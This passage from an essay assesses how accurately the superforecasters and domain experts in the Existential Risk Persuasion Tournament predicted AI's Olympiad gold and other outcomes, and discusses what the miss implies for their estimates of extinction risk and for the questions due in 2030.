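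The surprise that remained in July 2025 was mostly about which kind of system won gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written by a specialist days before the contest, gave AlphaProof or a similar formal system a 70% chance of gold. It gave a 60% chance that at least one general language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or show real creativity. Two language models then solved Problem 3. By the log score, that was a surprise of 4.3 bits, larger than the surprise for the XPT's experts. The XPT had asked about any AI, so its participants did not have to predict which method would work.

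The models benefited from an exam with only one very hard problem. Epoch AI noted that Evan Chen, who rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, gave Problem 6 a 50 and the other five 25 or less. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated that low. With a second hard problem, both models might have scored 28 points, which was one short of gold in 2024. If they had missed gold, the superforecasters' Brier score for gold by 2025 would have been 0.0005 instead of 0.95. Their median forecast would still have been about nine years late, given the perfect scores of 2026.

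## What did commentators conclude from the miss?

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, although the superforecasters did worse on AI. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

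The climate questions help explain how the superforecasters caught up. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, but the experts made larger errors. The experts thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters thought $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on both the climate questions and the AI benchmarks, which made them more accurate than the experts on carbon capture but less accurate on the Olympiad.

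The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts no change does well on those. It would have done badly on the Olympiad question, where no AI had come close to a gold by 2022 and there was hardly any trend to extend.

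The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. But pooling works best when people err in different directions, and on the Olympiad question most of the errors seem to have been in the same direction.

### Does the miss discredit low estimates of extinction risk?

The Olympiad forecast attracts attention partly because the same people also forecast the risk of human extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the domain experts put it at 6%, as the Forecasting Research Institute announced the following year. If the superforecasters were badly wrong about AI progress, readers may be tempted to dismiss their extinction estimate too.

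FRI's data do not support that inference. Its analysts sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than less accurate ones. The superforecasters' defenders therefore cannot cite a good short-run record as evidence that the low estimates are right, either.

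A critic could object that the test is too broad, since the 38 questions included bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. On the AI benchmarks, the group that worried more about AI forecast more accurately. The objection is fair, but this evidence for it is weak because it compares two groups on four closely related questions, and the groups differed in many ways besides their views on AI.

Expecting AI to advance quickly is also different from expecting it to kill everyone. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they became certain of this but did not change their minds about how dangerous AGI would be, their estimate of the risk from AGI would rise by about a third (1 ÷ 0.748 ≈ 1.34) and would still be very small. On these figures, their low estimates rest mainly on the belief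 that humanity would probably survive AGI, and a mathematics exam has little bearing on that belief.

The calculation looks different under another definition. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably deep transformation of society. Someone with that view has far more room to raise their estimate. However, the survey answers were not very consistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance before 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one.

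The timing of AI progress may matter even to people who expect no disaster soon. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* notes that some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. If AI arrives sooner than they expected, part of that risk may move into this century.

In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Agreeing on such questions beforehand is a sounder basis for an update than deciding after the Olympiad what the gold implied. Christiano's advance statement about his views was useful for the same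 reason.

### "They were all wrong"

Dylan Matthews reported the results to a wider audience in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), whose headline continued, "They were all wrong." He began with two well-informed people who had recently changed their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test of general reasoning and is known for deflating AI hype, had come to expect AGI sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had grown more pessimistic because he saw no easy way to give models the human ability to learn on the job. Matthews asked how someone who knew less than either of them could tell who was right. He considered FRI's work one of the most promising ways to settle such disputes.

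The headline is overstated, since the experts' forecast for the reading test QuALITY was close to the result. But the tournament did not identify a group that Matthews's reader could follow on every subject. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, and accuracy on the short-run questions did not indicate whose forecasts about extinction were right.

Matthews has since moved further towards the people who took AI seriously early. In 2015 he warned in an article that speculative worries about AI were distracting the effective altruism movement. Eleven years later, he wrote in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He argues that these people shared an openness to the possibility that AI would be a huge deal, rather than a single forecast. He says this openness led some of them to make career choices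 that turned out well, such as Chris Olah's decision to study what happens inside neural networks.

The XPT's experts look better by this standard. Their forecast of 8.6% looks poor now that the event has happened, but it was high enough to justify some preparation. However, they were also open to a boom in carbon capture, and people whose early bets succeeded are easier to identify than those who were just as open to a technology that went nowhere.

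### The medal and the method

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, found the July 2025 medal surprising but cared much more that the companies had won it with general-purpose language models instead of specialised provers. If the methods were as general as OpenAI said, he expected large gains in other kinds of reasoning. He acknowledged that the companies had disclosed few details and that nobody knew how far the methods would carry over. He thought Tao's objections about test conditions were minor compared with the fact that the models could solve such problems at all.

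Epoch AI thought the 2025 results were much less newsworthy. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. The other five were rated 25 or lower on Evan Chen's difficulty scale. Google's Deep Think had already solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30, a result announced in May, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. Solving five easier problems therefore did not demonstrate a new ability, and failing to solve the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

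The proofs supported this view. Problem 3 can be solved by trying the obvious substitutions, which both models did. Problem 1 was the easiest for people but more awkward for the models. It involves covering a triangular array of points with straight lines. In all but the smallest cases, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Chen makes this step in one sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra, probably because they lacked the spatial intuition to see it.

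Epoch AI did find one real accomplishment, the models' reliability. They had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Such reliability may matter in any field where experts recognise good work but cannot write a test for it. Mowshowitz was excited about much the same thing, but was more willing to assume that it would extend to other fields.

None of this makes the forecasting error smaller. Epoch AI was asking how much the July 2025 results added to what people knew that spring, whereas the XPT participants were forecasting as of October 2022. If models could already solve such problems before the contest, progress since 2022 had been even faster than the medal's date suggests. The easy exam brought the medal forward by a year or so at most.

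### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* presents such misses as part of a pattern in which AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade". Its evidence includes Steinhardt's 2021 contest and a follow-up for 2023, and forecasters underestimated AI progress in both.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey from the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results.

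| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the median forecasts were almost exact, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The worst miss was on Cybench, where some respondents did not extend the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish alarming scores.

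Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though respondents had given this only a 30% chance. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

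So the word "always" is wrong, as Open Philanthropy's review of the earlier Metaculus tournament also suggests. But the survey is little reason to excuse the XPT's superforecasters. Its respondents came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They also forecast only one year ahead. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

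### Why were the 2022 forecasts so low?

No rationales were published for the Olympiad question, so the evidence comes from the rest of the tournament. The best-documented cause is that participants expected investment in AI to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to rise by between 6.4% and 11% a year, and Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over three years, spending would grow about 1.4-fold at 11% a year and about sevenfold at 91%. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to become more efficient by at most 58% a year, below Epoch AI's range.

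Some of the teams with low spending forecasts argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting costs. They were using the recent past as a simple base rate for the near future. The experts as a whole forecast only slightly faster spending growth, at 5.7% to 19.5% a year. Low spending forecasts therefore help to explain why both experts and superforecasters predicted the gold too late, but not why the superforecasters predicted it even later than the experts.

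Lack of knowledge about AI may account for some of that difference. One superforecaster who took part recalled noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and said many superforecasters suspected that the recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. The tournament did include a few AI specialists, however. A defender of the superforecasters argued that they could read the same surveys of AI experts as everyone else, and that they are good at combining other people's opinions. Their Olympiad forecast was still well below the specialists'. But expertise helped only somewhat, since the specialists' own forecast was under 9%.

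Another explanation is that the forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original superforecasting project, has made a similar complaint about ForecastBench, an FRI test that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's. Its *Not So Fast* objects to the test's frozen set of human forecasts because discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work. The XPT gave participants four months to discuss and update their forecasts, so the objection applies only to the period after the forecasts closed. Later updates would not have helped anyone who needed to know in 2022 what AI would do by 2025.

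ChatGPT by itself may not have changed many minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its post-tournament survey, which put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, from November 2022 to February 2023, so some answers must have come after ChatGPT's release. Later events seem to have had more effect. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had over nine months. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, although the definitions and panels were different.

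In February 2026, FRI described superforecasters as the "most bullish" group on AI forecasting because their median forecast for when AI would beat them on ForecastBench was 2028. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report is very different from that summary.

Gold did not depend on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so their unexpected arrival is the least convincing excuse for the miss. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 came within a point of gold in 2024 by a different method. In 2025 a model that writes formal proofs as AlphaProof did, built by the company Harmonic, solved the same five problems as the language models. A forecaster who had never imagined a reasoning model could still have expected gold by 2025 from theorem provers. The two methods may have succeeded at about the same time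 because of something they share, such as the money and computing power whose growth the participants had underestimated.

### The questions due in 2030

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI domain experts 9%. The 9% is unreliable because it comes from five people, and the standard deviation of their median estimates roughly tripled during the tournament. The outcome also depends on Bostrom's public judgement, and he might use a strict definition or say nothing.

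If Bostrom affirms it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, because they gave that outcome 9% and the superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does not, the result will barely separate the groups, because the experts gave that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%.

Several other questions concern the economy, including American spending on computer research, the share of American output from software and information services, and how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) will also revisit green hydrogen and carbon capture, where both groups were too optimistic last time. Both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. FRI then plans to check again whether accuracy is related to any particular view of existential risk, this time for forecasts made five to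 eight years ahead.
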